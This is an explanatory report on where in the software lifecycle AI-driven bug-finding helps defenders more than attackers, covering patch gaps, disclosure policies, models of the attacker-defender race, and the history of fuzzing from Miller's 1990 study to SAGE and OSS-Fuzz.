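# Where in the software lifecycle AI bug-finding favors defenders over attackers

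## How a software flaw is introduced, found, fixed and attacked

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what the program should not allow, such as reading another person's files or taking control of the machine. An exploit is working code or input that uses a vulnerability to do this. Programmers introduce vulnerabilities by accident. Both defenders and attackers have searched for them with automated tools for decades. AI systems now do a growing share of that searching, and attackers can use systems as capable as those defenders use.

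If attackers and defenders have the same tools, better tools alone cannot determine who comes out ahead, but timing might. A software company can look for flaws in code that no user is running yet (pre-release scanning) or in software that people already use (post-release scanning). Finding a flaw after release has different consequences because the flaw stays dangerous until the fix has reached every machine that runs the software, and attackers can study the fix in the meantime.

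Suppose a programmer adds support for a new image format to a photo viewer. Each file in this format begins with the length of the data that follows. The new code sets aside a fixed amount of memory and copies in that length of data without checking that it will fit. Nearly every file works, but a file with a false length makes the program write past the end of that memory. A skilled attacker can sometimes use that kind of error to take control of the machine.

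### The tools that could find it

Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. A fuzzer aimed at the photo viewer would generate millions of image files, some with absurd length numbers, and record which ones crash the program. NIST, the US standards institute, includes fuzzing in its minimum standards for testing software. Only a tiny fraction of the inputs trigger a problem, but fuzzers can try so many with little supervision because they usually check for nothing subtler than a crash. A crash is also solid evidence that something went wrong. But a fuzzer cannot find an error that its inputs never reach, and it will usually miss one that causes no visible failure, such as showing one customer another customer's photos.

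Static analysis examines code for mistakes without running it. The simplest tools search for functions that have often caused flaws, while the most elaborate can verify that a piece of code correctly implements a communication protocol. In the photo viewer, an analyzer could trace the length number from the file to the copying step and report that the program never checks it along the way. Because static analysis works on fragments of a program, NIST recommends using it as soon as a programmer has written the code, before there is a whole program to run. Some of the warnings are doubtful, so someone has to sort through them. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, points out that simple pattern matching often produces more false alarms and misses more flaws.

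Here, an AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, operates other software and adjusts to the results. It can run the older tools. CSET describes agents that build a program, write the code connecting a fuzzer to the part under test, run the fuzzer, interpret the crashes and propose a fix. An agent can also read the code much as a human reviewer would, spot the missing length check, and make a single image file to test whether the flaw is real. If the viewer crashes, the agent has a proof of concept, which is an input that shows a flaw can be triggered but is not a full exploit. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than a crash, because no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it contains a flaw. That limit applies to AI as much as to the older tools.

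### Six stages in the life of the flaw

*Stronger with every update* (2026), by the Google team that secures the Chrome browser, divides a bug's life after it enters the code into five steps: someone finds it, someone judges how serious it is, someone fixes it, Google releases an update, and the user's browser restarts with the update in place. A comparison of pre-release and post-release scanning has to start earlier, before the flaw enters the code. The photo viewer's flaw can pass through six stages: a change under review, merged but unreleased code, released software, a committed fix, a published update and an installed update.

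The programmer submits the image code for review. Colleagues read it, and continuous integration (CI), a system that automatically builds and tests every code change, checks it. Only insiders can see the change if a company keeps its code private, but in many open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, it is public from the start. A defender who finds the flaw at this stage sends the change back, and the programmer adds the missing check. No user has the code yet, so nobody has to install a fix, and an attacker who spots the flaw in a public project cannot yet use it against anyone.

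Google has AI models scan changes at this point in Chrome's development, because scans of the whole codebase cannot keep up with developers' changes. But reviewing changes one at a time can miss flaws, because code that is safe in isolation can become dangerous when somebody edits a different part of the program. Google's team calls this problem the "latent security issue". Suppose the length check did exist, in a separate function, and a colleague deleted it a year later as redundant. The deletion would look harmless to a human or AI reviewer who did not also consider the image code that depended on it.

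After approval, the change becomes merged but unreleased code, which is in the shared codebase but not yet in anything ordinary users run. Its readers are the same as before, plus anyone who tests early versions. Chromium is the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome. Its *Chrome Security Update FAQ* advises companies that reuse parts of the browser to follow the stable branch, since newer branches may contain more short-lived security bugs that the project will fix before release. If the developers find the flaw at this stage, they have to make a second change and perhaps redo some work, but users still have nothing to install. Public code is now somewhat useful to an attacker, because someone with the same AI tools as the developers can find the flaw the day it enters the codebase, keep quiet, and hope it survives until release.

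After release, the photo viewer is on, say, a million machines. Keeping its source code private no longer keeps attackers out, because every user receives a binary, the form of the program that a computer runs. An attacker can run the binary, fuzz it and partly reconstruct how it works. An attacker who finds the flaw first can use it as a zero-day, meaning before the software's maker has disclosed or fixed it. A defender who finds it first can start on a fix, but the million machines remain just as vulnerable until they receive it.

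That defender may well be an outsider, who would usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker about the flaw privately and publishing it only after a fix or an agreed delay. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from an American center that handles such reports, acknowledges that security people still disagree about when to publish and in how much detail. Google Project Zero (2019), the policy of a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, sets a deadline of 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days. The team had previously let makers set the pace, and many fixes took more than six months. It also had growing evidence of rediscovery, in which two parties find the same flaw independently, so an attacker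 may already know about a flaw that a researcher has reported privately.

The fourth stage begins when the viewer's developers add the missing length check to their codebase. This is a committed fix, which no user has yet. Outsiders can't see the fix if the codebase is private, but if it is public, they can see it before users receive it and use it to find the flaw. Comparing software before and after a fix to learn which flaw the fix removed is called patch diffing. Google Project Zero regards a public source code patch as "usually equivalent to a public disclosure", even when nothing marks it as a security matter. Chromium hides its reports of serious bugs to try to limit the damage, as its *Chrome Security FAQ* explains, but the changed code is public.

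Ressler (2023), in *The Chromium Chronicle #32*, tells Chrome's developers not to bother disguising a fix, because attackers will work around the disguise. Ressler also says that the fix for a flaw should not wait for a later release just because the flaw has been in the browser for years, since the flaw becomes much easier to exploit once the fix is public. Defenders can still benefit from bug-finding at this stage by looking for faulty fixes. CSET warns that some fixes block one route to a flaw without removing its root cause. An AI agent that attacks the repaired code can catch some of these, but its failure to break in does not prove that the fix is sound.

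Once the update is published, users can install it to protect themselves. Attackers who could not read the source code can now study the fix too, by comparing the old binary with the new one. The flaw will often receive a CVE, an entry with a standard identifier in the public catalog of disclosed vulnerabilities, which the CVE Program's *About CVE* describes as a way to make sure that professionals are discussing the same issue. A company can check the software it runs against that catalog and discover, for example, that it still has a vulnerable version of a photo viewer, and an attacker can use the same catalog to choose targets. The flaw is now an n-day, a vulnerability that has a public disclosure or fix but is still present on systems that lack the fix. Chromium considers n-day exploits much more accessible to attackers than zero-day exploits, so how fast an attacker can turn a patch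 into a working exploit matters a great deal.

Installing an update removes the flaw from that machine only, and an attacker who knows about the flaw can still exploit it on machines that haven't been updated. Users can be slow to install fixes, and even an automatic update may need some help from them. Chrome downloads new versions by itself but generally applies them only when it restarts, and Google says the wait for that restart contributes significantly to n-day risk.

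The patch gap is the time between the fourth stage and the sixth, though people measure it differently. Ressler counts from when a developer adds the fix to the code until Google ships it. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, reports that many people count from the release of a fix until the user installs it. Attackers have an opportunity during both periods, so the useful definition is the longer one, from when outsiders can see the fix until a given system has it.

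### Four ways of delivering software

People install and update the photo viewer themselves. Much software reaches its users in other ways, which changes the last three stages.

A hosted service, such as web-based email, runs on its maker's own computers. The maker both writes and installs the fix, so those three stages can become a single operation that outsiders don't see. Attackers can probe the service from outside, but they normally have neither the source code nor a binary, so they have no old and new versions to compare. The maker also doesn't have to publish anything. CERT/CC finds public disclosure less common for flaws of this kind, and according to Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024), cloud companies customarily stayed silent in the past unless customers had to act.

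The rules of the CVE catalog matched that custom. According to Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022), a rule added in 2019 allowed an entry for a cloud flaw if customers or other companies had to act to resolve it. In June 2024 Microsoft announced that it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to act. Less severe cloud flaws can still appear and be fixed without a public record, so CVE counts cover software that users install more completely than software that companies host.

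At the other extreme of visibility, anyone can read Chromium's code, including each fix on the day it lands. Google's defense is to get fixes to users quickly. Chrome, which updates itself, receives security updates every week, and in September 2026 it moved from a new version every four weeks to one every two. Mason and Ravichandran (2026), in *Fresher features, faster fixes*, say the reasons for the change include the patch gap and the larger number of fixes that now result from AI discovery tools. An update still takes effect only after the browser restarts. Google is developing a way to replace parts of the browser while it runs, and on Macs, Chrome already restarts itself if an update is waiting and the user has closed every window.

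An open-source library is code that other programmers build into their own products. If the photo viewer's image code were such a library, a fix from its developers would not protect users until each product that contains the library adopted the new version, released its own update and got that update installed. Willis calls the delay between the library's fix and its adoption by the companies that ship the code to users the "upstream patch gap". To warn those companies sooner, Project Zero began a trial in 2025 of announcing which product is affected within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details.

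Chrome alone depends on more than 2,300 outside components, about 1,700 of which reach users in some form. In 2026, Google began moving them all to automatic updates. Other companies' software also depends on parts of Chrome. Security bugs in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in web pages, are so frequent that Chromium tells other companies that use it to take a new version every week rather than pick individual fixes.

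Firmware is the software inside a device such as a router, a camera or a phone's radio chip. A fix may have to pass from the chip's maker to the device's maker before the owner can install it, and manufacturers eventually stop issuing fixes. Two American agencies, CISA and the FBI, and Britain's cybersecurity center, the NCSC, call network equipment "end-of-support" when its manufacturer no longer monitors it for defects or supplies patches. Such devices are a known target for attackers, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, partly because they sit at the boundary of a network and get no patches for new flaws. These devices never reach the sixth stage. If the maker fixes the same flaw in a newer model that shares the code, attackers can learn from that fix how to break into the old model for as long as it is in use.

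### When an advantage lasts

Finding a flaw gives defenders a lasting advantage if they remove it before attackers can use it, and if the finding gives attackers no head start against people who are still exposed.

The photo viewer's flaw meets both conditions if a check catches it during review. If a researcher finds it after release, the first condition depends on whether an attacker found it first, and the second on how many people still run the old version once the fix is public. A hosted service can meet the second condition almost automatically, but not the first, because an attacker may have had access for months before the maker noticed the flaw. A library usually has more trouble with the second, because even when its developers act promptly, attackers learn about the flaw from the public fix before most of the affected products have adopted it.

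A finding that fails the test can still be worthwhile. Leaving the flaw alone is risky because an attacker with the same tools may find it anyway, and installing the fix removes the flaw from each machine. But between the fix's release and its last installation, some users face an attacker who knows more than before. That period may be short for a browser that updates itself, but for a router that no longer receives updates, it lasts until the owner throws the router away.

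## What models of the race between defenders and attackers predict

Because a public fix can tip off attackers, finding a flaw in released software could in principle do more harm than leaving it alone. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), worked out when a researcher who finds a flaw should report it. Later models cover what happens when both sides search harder, whether the flaws ever run out, and how much the wait for users to install fixes matters. All of these models are heavily simplified, and most of their disagreements result from different assumptions about how often attackers and defenders find the same flaw and how long a fix takes to reach users.

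### When reporting a flaw pays

Rescorla imagines someone who is the first to find a flaw in a widely used program. If this person reports it, the maker publishes a fix, and attackers go after everyone who hasn't installed it. Call the damage from those attacks Cpub. If the finder keeps quiet, perhaps nobody finds the flaw again and it does no harm. But there is a probability p that an attacker finds it and uses it in secret, causing damage Cpriv, until somebody notices and the public round of attacks follows anyway. Reporting reduces the expected damage only if

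p × (Cpriv + Cpub) > Cpub

If secret attacks do as much damage as public ones, p has to be above one half. Rescorla thought secret attacks probably do less damage, because fewer attackers know about the flaw and heavy use would reveal it. In that case, p has to be even higher.

Rescorla had no direct measurement of p, so he estimated it from how quickly programs run out of flaws. If people find flaws in random order and the supply is dwindling, somebody will probably find any given flaw before long, but a supply that shows no sign of dwindling must be so large that two people will seldom find the same flaw. He took 1,391 flaws from a NIST database as it stood in May 2003 and looked for a slowdown in discoveries. He found no reliable slowdown for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, only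 the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

Pooling all the data, which exaggerates the decline, gave a half-life of around three years (the paper has 2.5 in one place and 3.5 in another). Even then the case for reporting was weak, because damage later counts for less than damage now, even if someone would eventually find every flaw. At standard discount rates of 3% to 12% a year, reporting is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker would do at least 12% to 52% more damage than discovery by a researcher, which Rescorla doubted.

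The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that bugs are found in random order. In 2004, a critic objected on a mailing list that others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that rediscovery was an open question that had not been studied enough. Later evidence on depletion also counted somewhat against Rescorla's argument. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) found that the operating system OpenBSD was running out of flaws, although a larger dataset subsequently showed that the decline started later and was slower than Ozment had first estimated.

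Before release, a flaw that a programmer removes during code review needs no public fix, so the damage on the right-hand side of Rescorla's inequality drops to zero. Finding the flaw then reduces expected harm if there is any chance that an attacker would have found it later, and only the cost of the search counts against it. Rescorla notes in a footnote that the balance changes if a maker can fix flaws without disclosing them, but he was thinking of released software, where open-source code or patch diffing can reveal the fix.

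### How often two parties find the same flaw

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measured how often two different parties reported the same flaw, using records of more than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%. It was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, whose records covered only 2016 and 2017. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. That clustering is hard to explain if flaws are found in random order. So is the discovery of Heartbleed, a serious OpenSSL flaw that nobody noticed for three years until a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other.

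Other estimates are lower. Ozment had found that Microsoft credited more than one finder for just under 8% of the vulnerabilities in its security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND studied a private stockpile of more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year.

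The RAND figure is a yearly rate, while Herr and colleagues count every duplicate in records spanning up to eight years. The two studies also cover different groups of people. Researchers who report bugs to Google often examine the same new version at the same time and may well use similar tools, whereas the owners of a stockpile have strong reason to prefer flaws that others will miss. Both methods also undercount rediscoveries, because nobody gets credit for reporting a flaw that the maker has already fixed, and an attacker who rediscovers a flaw and stays silent appears in neither dataset.

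The software's age may matter too. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports a model in which the bugs found by attackers and defenders overlap by 9% in young software but 0.8% in mature products. HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programs, describes what appears to be the same model in *The Wolves of Vuln Street* and concludes that better discovery tools would deplete attackers' stockpiles more efficiently than paying for individual bugs.

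All these figures predate AI agents. If attackers and defenders now run the same few models, they could find the same flaws far more often than human researchers did. That would raise Rescorla's p, and therefore the value of reporting a flaw in released software.

### What happens when both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, treat the search as a contest. The defended software contains N flaws. The attacker's effort finds A of them and the defender's finds D. The attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has not found. If the two searches are independent, the expected number of zero-days is

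A × (N − D) / N

The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the contest and that each unit of effort finds one more flaw until none are left.

Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides always make the same effort. If each finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 zero-days, because on average the defender will have found only one of the attacker's 10. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25, which is the maximum. After that, extra effort helps the defender, and the figure falls to 16 when each side finds 80 and to zero when each finds all 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive. They compare it to guarding a border, where a wall along the whole line is worth much more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can choose to cross where there is no wall. In their appendix, the pattern still holds when they allow for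 diminishing returns and for overlap between the two searches, though overlap favors the defender.

The rediscovery figures suggest that the world was short of the peak before AI agents. If the two sides search independently, the share of one side's finds that the other side also has equals the share of all flaws the other side has found. A rediscovery rate of about 13% would then mean that each side had found about 13% of the flaws, far short of the 50% at which more searching starts to help defenders. If the searches were correlated, the true share would be lower. The estimate is rough because Herr and colleagues compared bug reporters with one another, not attackers with defenders. But it fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's expectation that better automated tools would favor attackers at first.

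The formula also counts a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender has found it. This is accurate before release, but afterward it ignores the patch gap.

### Whether the flaws run out

Defenders reach the favorable side of the peak only if they can find most of the flaws. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, a report for CSET, looked at how discovery slows down as a search continues. In their model the rate of new discoveries after time t is

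C / t^α

where C is the initial rate and the exponent α sets how fast the search dries up. Everything depends on whether α is above or below 1. Above 1, the search finds a limited number of flaws and then effectively stops. Below 1, it keeps finding more for as long as it runs, at least in the mathematics. Real software has a finite number of flaws, though Lohn and Jackson saw no sign that human researchers were getting near the limit.

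Lohn and Jackson took the exponents (α) from earlier studies. Simple fuzzing, which changes inputs at random without information about what they do inside the program, had an α between 2 and 4, while a crowd of people in bug-reporting programs had an α of about 0.4. Their technical companion paper also estimates the initial rates of discovery. With those rates and an α of 3, the fuzzer would find just over 40 flaws in total, nearly all of them in the first month. The people would start far more slowly but find about 100 flaws after a year and more than 400 after ten years.

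Lohn and Jackson conclude that a tool that only searches faster helps defenders, because they can use it to find all the flaws it is able to find before release. A more creative tool, one with a lower α, might do more harm than good, because it would keep finding flaws in software that people already use, and users are slow to install fixes. An AI agent that reads code the way a human reviewer does is presumably more like the crowd than the fuzzer, so this concern applies to tools now in use.

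But the discovery model behind the warning has only one searcher, so it doesn't account for whether an attacker would have found the flaw anyway. When attackers have equally creative tools, a defender who declines to search leaves those flaws for them to find.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, reached a more encouraging result for defenders who search first. They analyzed more than four years of computing time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. Finding the same flaws in half the time took twice as many machines. Finding additional flaws in the same time took far more, because each new flaw required multiplying the number of machines, perhaps by two. Their explanation is that a few flaws are easy to trigger with random inputs and a great many are extremely hard.

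In one example, a company running a fuzzer on 25,000 machines has stopped finding bugs. It rents 100 times as many machines, 2.5 million, for a month, finds five more critical bugs and fixes them. Because those bugs are fixed, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines, 100 times as many as the company rented, to find another five in a month.

In Lohn and Jackson's terms, Böhme and Falk's law corresponds to an α of exactly 1, the borderline between a search that eventually runs out of new flaws and one that doesn't. The fuzzers they tested were also more sophisticated than those that produced the exponents of 2 to 4, since they kept inputs that reached new parts of the program. But the barrier applies only to someone using the same fuzzer. Practitioners responding to the paper pointed out that a better method of generating inputs can cut the computing needed to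 reach a flaw by orders of magnitude, so an attacker with such a method doesn't need those 250 million machines. Böhme and Falk agreed that the answer was smarter fuzzers rather than more machines.

### The wait for installation

Lohn and Jackson model the period after a flaw becomes public as a race with three parts: writing the fix, installing it, and writing an exploit. About 80% of flaws already have a fix when they become public. Of the rest, about 80% have one within two months, and the share fixed over time follows a curve that rises quickly and then flattens (a Weibull distribution). Attackers have an exploit for about half of flaws within 50 days.

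Installation is slower. The share of machines with an available fix after t days is

1 − e^(−t/144)

which reaches one half at about 100 days. Lohn and Jackson chose the constant to match a study in which half of all flaws had reached that point by then.

They then changed one speed at a time. Writing fixes instantly would reduce the peak share of exposed machines by only about 13%, while making installation five times faster would reduce it by about 25%. The gap widens later. They report that faster installation would cut exposure at day 100 by "400 percent", which can't be literally true. For a sense of the scale, the installation formula implies that the share of machines still missing an available fix after 100 days would drop from 50% to about 3%.

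Attackers would gain more than defenders if AI could write both exploits and fixes instantly. Lohn and Jackson estimate that 30% more systems would be exposed at day 100 than with neither technology, because users would still install fixes at the old pace. They say the models are too uncertain for precise projections. The models also treat delays as independent, although a flaw that is easy to exploit may also be easy to fix. The ranking is more reliable than the numbers, because a fix protects users only after they install it.

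### An illustration with 100 flaws

In an example with invented numbers, a release candidate (the version a company intends to ship unless it finds a serious problem) has 100 flaws. The defender's AI and the attacker's AI can each find 80 of them. If the defender doesn't scan, the attacker will have 80 flaws to use.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the defender scans it before release and removes the 80 it finds. If the attacker's tool also finds 80% of flaws and the two searches are independent, the attacker finds 16 of the remaining 20. If both tools find exactly the same flaws, the attacker finds none. Real tools would fall somewhere in between.

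If the defender instead runs the same scan on release day, while the attacker is also searching, the attacker has 80 usable flaws in either case. All 80 stay usable on each machine until it receives the fixes. If the searches are independent, the fixes help the attacker at first. The defender's 80 finds include 16 that the attacker missed, and an attacker who studies the fixes learns about those too, which makes 96 flaws usable against any machine without the update.

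| Defender's scan | Overlap of the two searches | Usable on release day | Usable on a machine without the fixes, once they are public | Usable on a machine with the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Independent | 16 | No fixes needed | 16 |
| Before release | Identical | 0 | No fixes needed | 0 |
| After release | Independent | 80 | 96 | 16 |
| After release | Identical | 80 | 80 | 0 |

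Both scans eventually lead to the same result, but what users experience before then differs. At the installation rate in Lohn and Jackson's model, half the machines would still lack the fixes after 100 days.

These counts overstate the defender's gain because an attacker may need only one good flaw, so cutting the usable flaws from 80 to 16 doesn't make the attacker five times weaker. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) builds a conceptual model around this point, in which an attacker needs one path that works and a defender has to account for all of them. Leaving 16 flaws may then be little better for the defender than leaving 80, while leaving none is much better, so the overlap between the two searches matters a great deal.

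But a year later, a better model comes out and finds 80% of the flaws the old one missed. The company's scan before release left 20 of the original 100 flaws in the product, and either side can now find 16 of them. If both sides had identical old tools, the attacker goes from no usable flaws to 16 as soon as the new model is available. The defender can't remove these flaws quietly because the product has already been released, and each machine has to install the fixes. Even if the defender got the new model early and had every fix ready 30 days before attackers got the model, only about 19% of machines would have the fixes by then, at the same installation rate.

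The early scan was still worth doing, because without it the new model would have found 96 flaws in released software instead of 16. But it could find only the flaws that its model was able to detect, so the defender has to scan the old code again, after release, whenever a better model appears.

### The long run and the transition

Google expects AI to make software more dangerous at first and much safer eventually, and Anthropic has taken a similar position. deSouza (2026), the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, predicts in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* that developers will build AI vulnerability discovery into how they write software and that code will become harder to exploit than ever. Until then he sees "a critical window of risk", in which attackers use AI to find flaws in existing software while defenders are still hardening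 it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model supports this view, provided that defenders become able to find a large majority of their flaws and do so faster than programmers add new ones. Suppose the company in the 100-flaw example writes another batch of code with 100 new flaws every year, scans it with the latest model before shipping it, and rescans everything already released. Each year's model again finds 80% of what the previous one missed. Each transition to a new model would then expose fewer flaws in released software: 16 in the first year, about 6 in the second and about 2 in the third.

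That decline depends on generous assumptions. If AI helps the company write ten times as much code, there are ten times as many new flaws to catch. If the remaining flaws get harder and harder to find, as they did for Böhme and Falk's fuzzers, each new model might expose only a few of them, and the transition would last many years. Some early evidence supports the optimists. In 2026 Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute, looked for reductions in threats, vulnerabilities and consequences across the internet and suggested that defenders may be gaining momentum, especially in software security.

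The most serious objection is that finding flaws is no longer what holds defenders back. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026) argues that the limits are now checking whether reported flaws are real, maintainers' time, and users' capacity to absorb patches. If so, a better model adds to the known flaws that defenders haven't fixed and attackers can exploit. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, also makes the outcome depend on how quickly fixes are installed. Large organizations delay updates because an update may break something, which gives attackers time to exploit the flaws, so defenders gain the advantage only if AI can also test and install fixes quickly.

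Lohn and Jackson's figures support the objection for released software, since even instant fixes left more machines exposed when exploits were also instant. The objection is weaker before release because there is no wait for installation, the slowest step in their model. Someone still has to check each finding and repair the code, though, and a team with too many reports may ship some flaws anyway.

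## What fuzzing has shown since 1988

Fuzzing is the longest real test of how an automated bug-finder affects attackers and defenders. The first fuzzers were free to download by the early 1990s, and attackers could use them as easily as the companies whose programs they crashed. In April 2026, Anthropic released its AI model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so that they could start securing important software first. In Anthropic's report on the model, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that early fuzzers raised fears of helping attackers, and did help them, but are now a critical part of defense. They expect language models to end up the same way. The history mostly supports their account of where fuzzing ended up, but defenders took decades to get there.

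### A free tool that few companies used

Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, got the idea for fuzzing during a thunderstorm in the fall of 1988. According to *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), he had dialed in to his office computer from home, and the storm put noise on the phone line. The stray characters crashed ordinary programs.

Miller and his students wrote a program that fed random characters to Unix utilities, the small standard programs that do jobs such as sorting text. A utility failed the test if it crashed or stopped responding. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1990) reported that 25% to 33% of the utilities failed on each version of Unix tested. It also suggested that the method might help find security holes. This was a reasonable guess, since the Morris worm had just crippled the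 early internet by exploiting the most common kind of error the study found, access beyond the end of a piece of memory. *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2021) describes the reviews of the 1990 paper as "outright hostile and insulting".

Miller's group repeated the test several times over the next 30 years.

| Year | Systems | Utilities that crashed or hung |
|---|---|---|
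| 1990 | Unix versions from several makers | 25–33% |
| 1995 | Seven commercial Unix versions | 15–43% |
| 1995 | Linux | 9% |
| 1995 | GNU (free versions of the Unix utilities) | 6% |
| 2006 | MacOS | 7% |
| 2020 | Linux | 12% |
| 2020 | MacOS | 16% |
| 2020 | FreeBSD | 19% |

*Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995) found that all three commercial systems from the first study had improved. The failure rate for Hewlett-Packard's, for example, had fallen from 33% to 18%. But about 40% of the bugs that Miller's group had reported in 1990 were still there in exactly the same form. The group had given away the fuzzer, the random inputs that caused the crashes, and the file and line number of the faulty code, and people had downloaded more than 2,000 copies. Attackers could have used the same information to find the bugs that the companies had left unfixed for five years. Miller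 and colleagues guessed that basic utilities were neglected because fixing them brought little glory.

The higher failure rates in 2020 may partly reflect changes in the tests rather than worse software. The set of utilities had changed, and the largest inputs were about a thousand times as big as in the earlier studies. Nine of the utilities failed only on inputs larger than the old maximum. But several of the bugs dated from 1994, and the group concluded that most of the failures would never have reached users if the makers had run these simple tests before each release. One of the MacOS failures was a bug that the utility's developers had already fixed, but Apple was still shipping the old version.

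AI may now write code with fewer such bugs. For *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 write ten Linux utilities from their manuals, under human direction. When they fuzzed the programs, the AI-written versions were typically as reliable as the human-written ones, and often more so. The AI-written versions had fewer memory errors but more hangs. The model may have learned from the originals in training, although the researchers saw no noticeable similarity in the code. Writing a utility that already has a detailed manual is also easier than most programming. The researchers warn that the quality depends heavily on the instructions and on the person directing the work.

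### Microsoft before and after release

Fuzzing became prominent in July 2006, when a project called the Month of Browser Bugs published a new browser bug every day. Microsoft eventually required fuzzing for every part of every product that accepts untrusted data. At first, its fuzzers made random changes to valid files, which takes little effort but rarely gets past precise checks. If a program fails only when a 32-bit input x satisfies x + 3 = 13, a random guess has one chance in 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, of triggering the failure.

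Microsoft's SAGE tool calculated these values instead of guessing them. It ran the program on an ordinary input, such as x = 0, and recorded the condition that determined which branch the program took, here x + 3 ≠ 13. Then it reversed the condition to x + 3 = 13 and solved for x = 10, which sends the program down the other branch. By repeating this for one condition after another, SAGE could reach code that random changes to the input would almost never reach. This method is called whitebox fuzzing because it uses information from inside the program.

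In December 2006 a researcher told Microsoft about a flaw in how Windows reads animated cursors. Exploit code appeared in the wild, and in April 2007 Microsoft had to publish an emergency fix outside its monthly schedule. Extensive random fuzzing had missed the flaw. SAGE later found it in under eight hours on a single processor core, starting from an ordinary cursor file, but this was too late to help users. *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* (Godefroid et al., 2008) reports that SAGE also found more than 30 new bugs in large Windows applications that Microsoft had already shipped.

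Microsoft then used SAGE while developing Windows 7. *Billions and Billions of Constraints* (Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar) credits it with one-third of the bugs that file fuzzing found in that period. Microsoft usually ran SAGE last, so the company's other methods had missed those bugs. SAGE's developers estimated that it saved millions of dollars, mainly by avoiding security updates to more than a billion PCs. Even at a tenth of a cent per PC in electricity or lost time, one update to a billion PCs costs $1 million.

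This is about as direct a comparison of pre-release and post-release scanning as the history of fuzzing offers. The same tool found the same sort of bug in both periods, but no user had to install a patch for the bugs it found before Windows 7 shipped. The one-third figure counts only bugs that file fuzzing could find, so it doesn't measure the share of all Windows 7 flaws that Microsoft caught before release.

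### Fuzzing every day

Google then began fuzzing code continuously as developers changed it. It built a system called ClusterFuzz that ran Chrome's fuzzers on a large pool of machines. Open-source projects rarely had anything comparable. In 2014 the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL exposed about 2 million web servers to the theft of private data. Fuzzers can find this flaw, and it later became a standard demonstration for fuzzing tools.

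In 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that runs ClusterFuzz on important open-source projects. A project's developers write fuzz targets, short pieces of code that pass generated inputs to the part of the program being tested. OSS-Fuzz regularly builds the latest version of the code and fuzzes it. When it finds a new bug, it identifies roughly which change introduced the bug and sends the developers a private report with an input that triggers the failure. The report becomes public 30 days after a fix or 90 days after it was sent, whichever comes first.

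The service covered 1,288 projects by January 2025, according to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025). Of the 72,660 reports the paper collected, 56,173 were marked as fixed. When the service covered a little over 1,000 projects, an official tally listed more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 bugs.

Most of these bugs would be of limited use to an attacker. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) examined 23,907 reports and found that for 52%, the main risk was that a program would crash or run out of resources. About 14% could reveal the contents of memory. Only 2% were writes past the end of a buffer, the kind of error in the photo viewer example.

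Ding and Le Goues found only 98 reports that had led to a CVE. They regard this as a weakness, because companies that rely on the CVE catalog won't hear about serious flaws in open-source code they use. CVE counts are also a poor measure of what early scanning achieves, since a bug that developers remove before release normally gets no entry.

### How soon continuous fuzzing catches a bug

A project that joins OSS-Fuzz often gets a burst of bug reports at the start. Shirai and colleagues analyzed about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects, nearly all of which had one session a day. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects, and the second in 20%. By the 26th session the share was below 5%, and it later settled at around 2.2%. At that rate, daily fuzzing finds a new bug in an average project on about eight days a year.

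Much of the early burst consists of old bugs. Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, traced 8,114 bugs to the change that had probably introduced them, and 47% were older than the project's use of OSS-Fuzz. The number of new reports fell over time in 94.6% of the projects they studied, but in only 51.9% when they left out the bugs that predated fuzzing.

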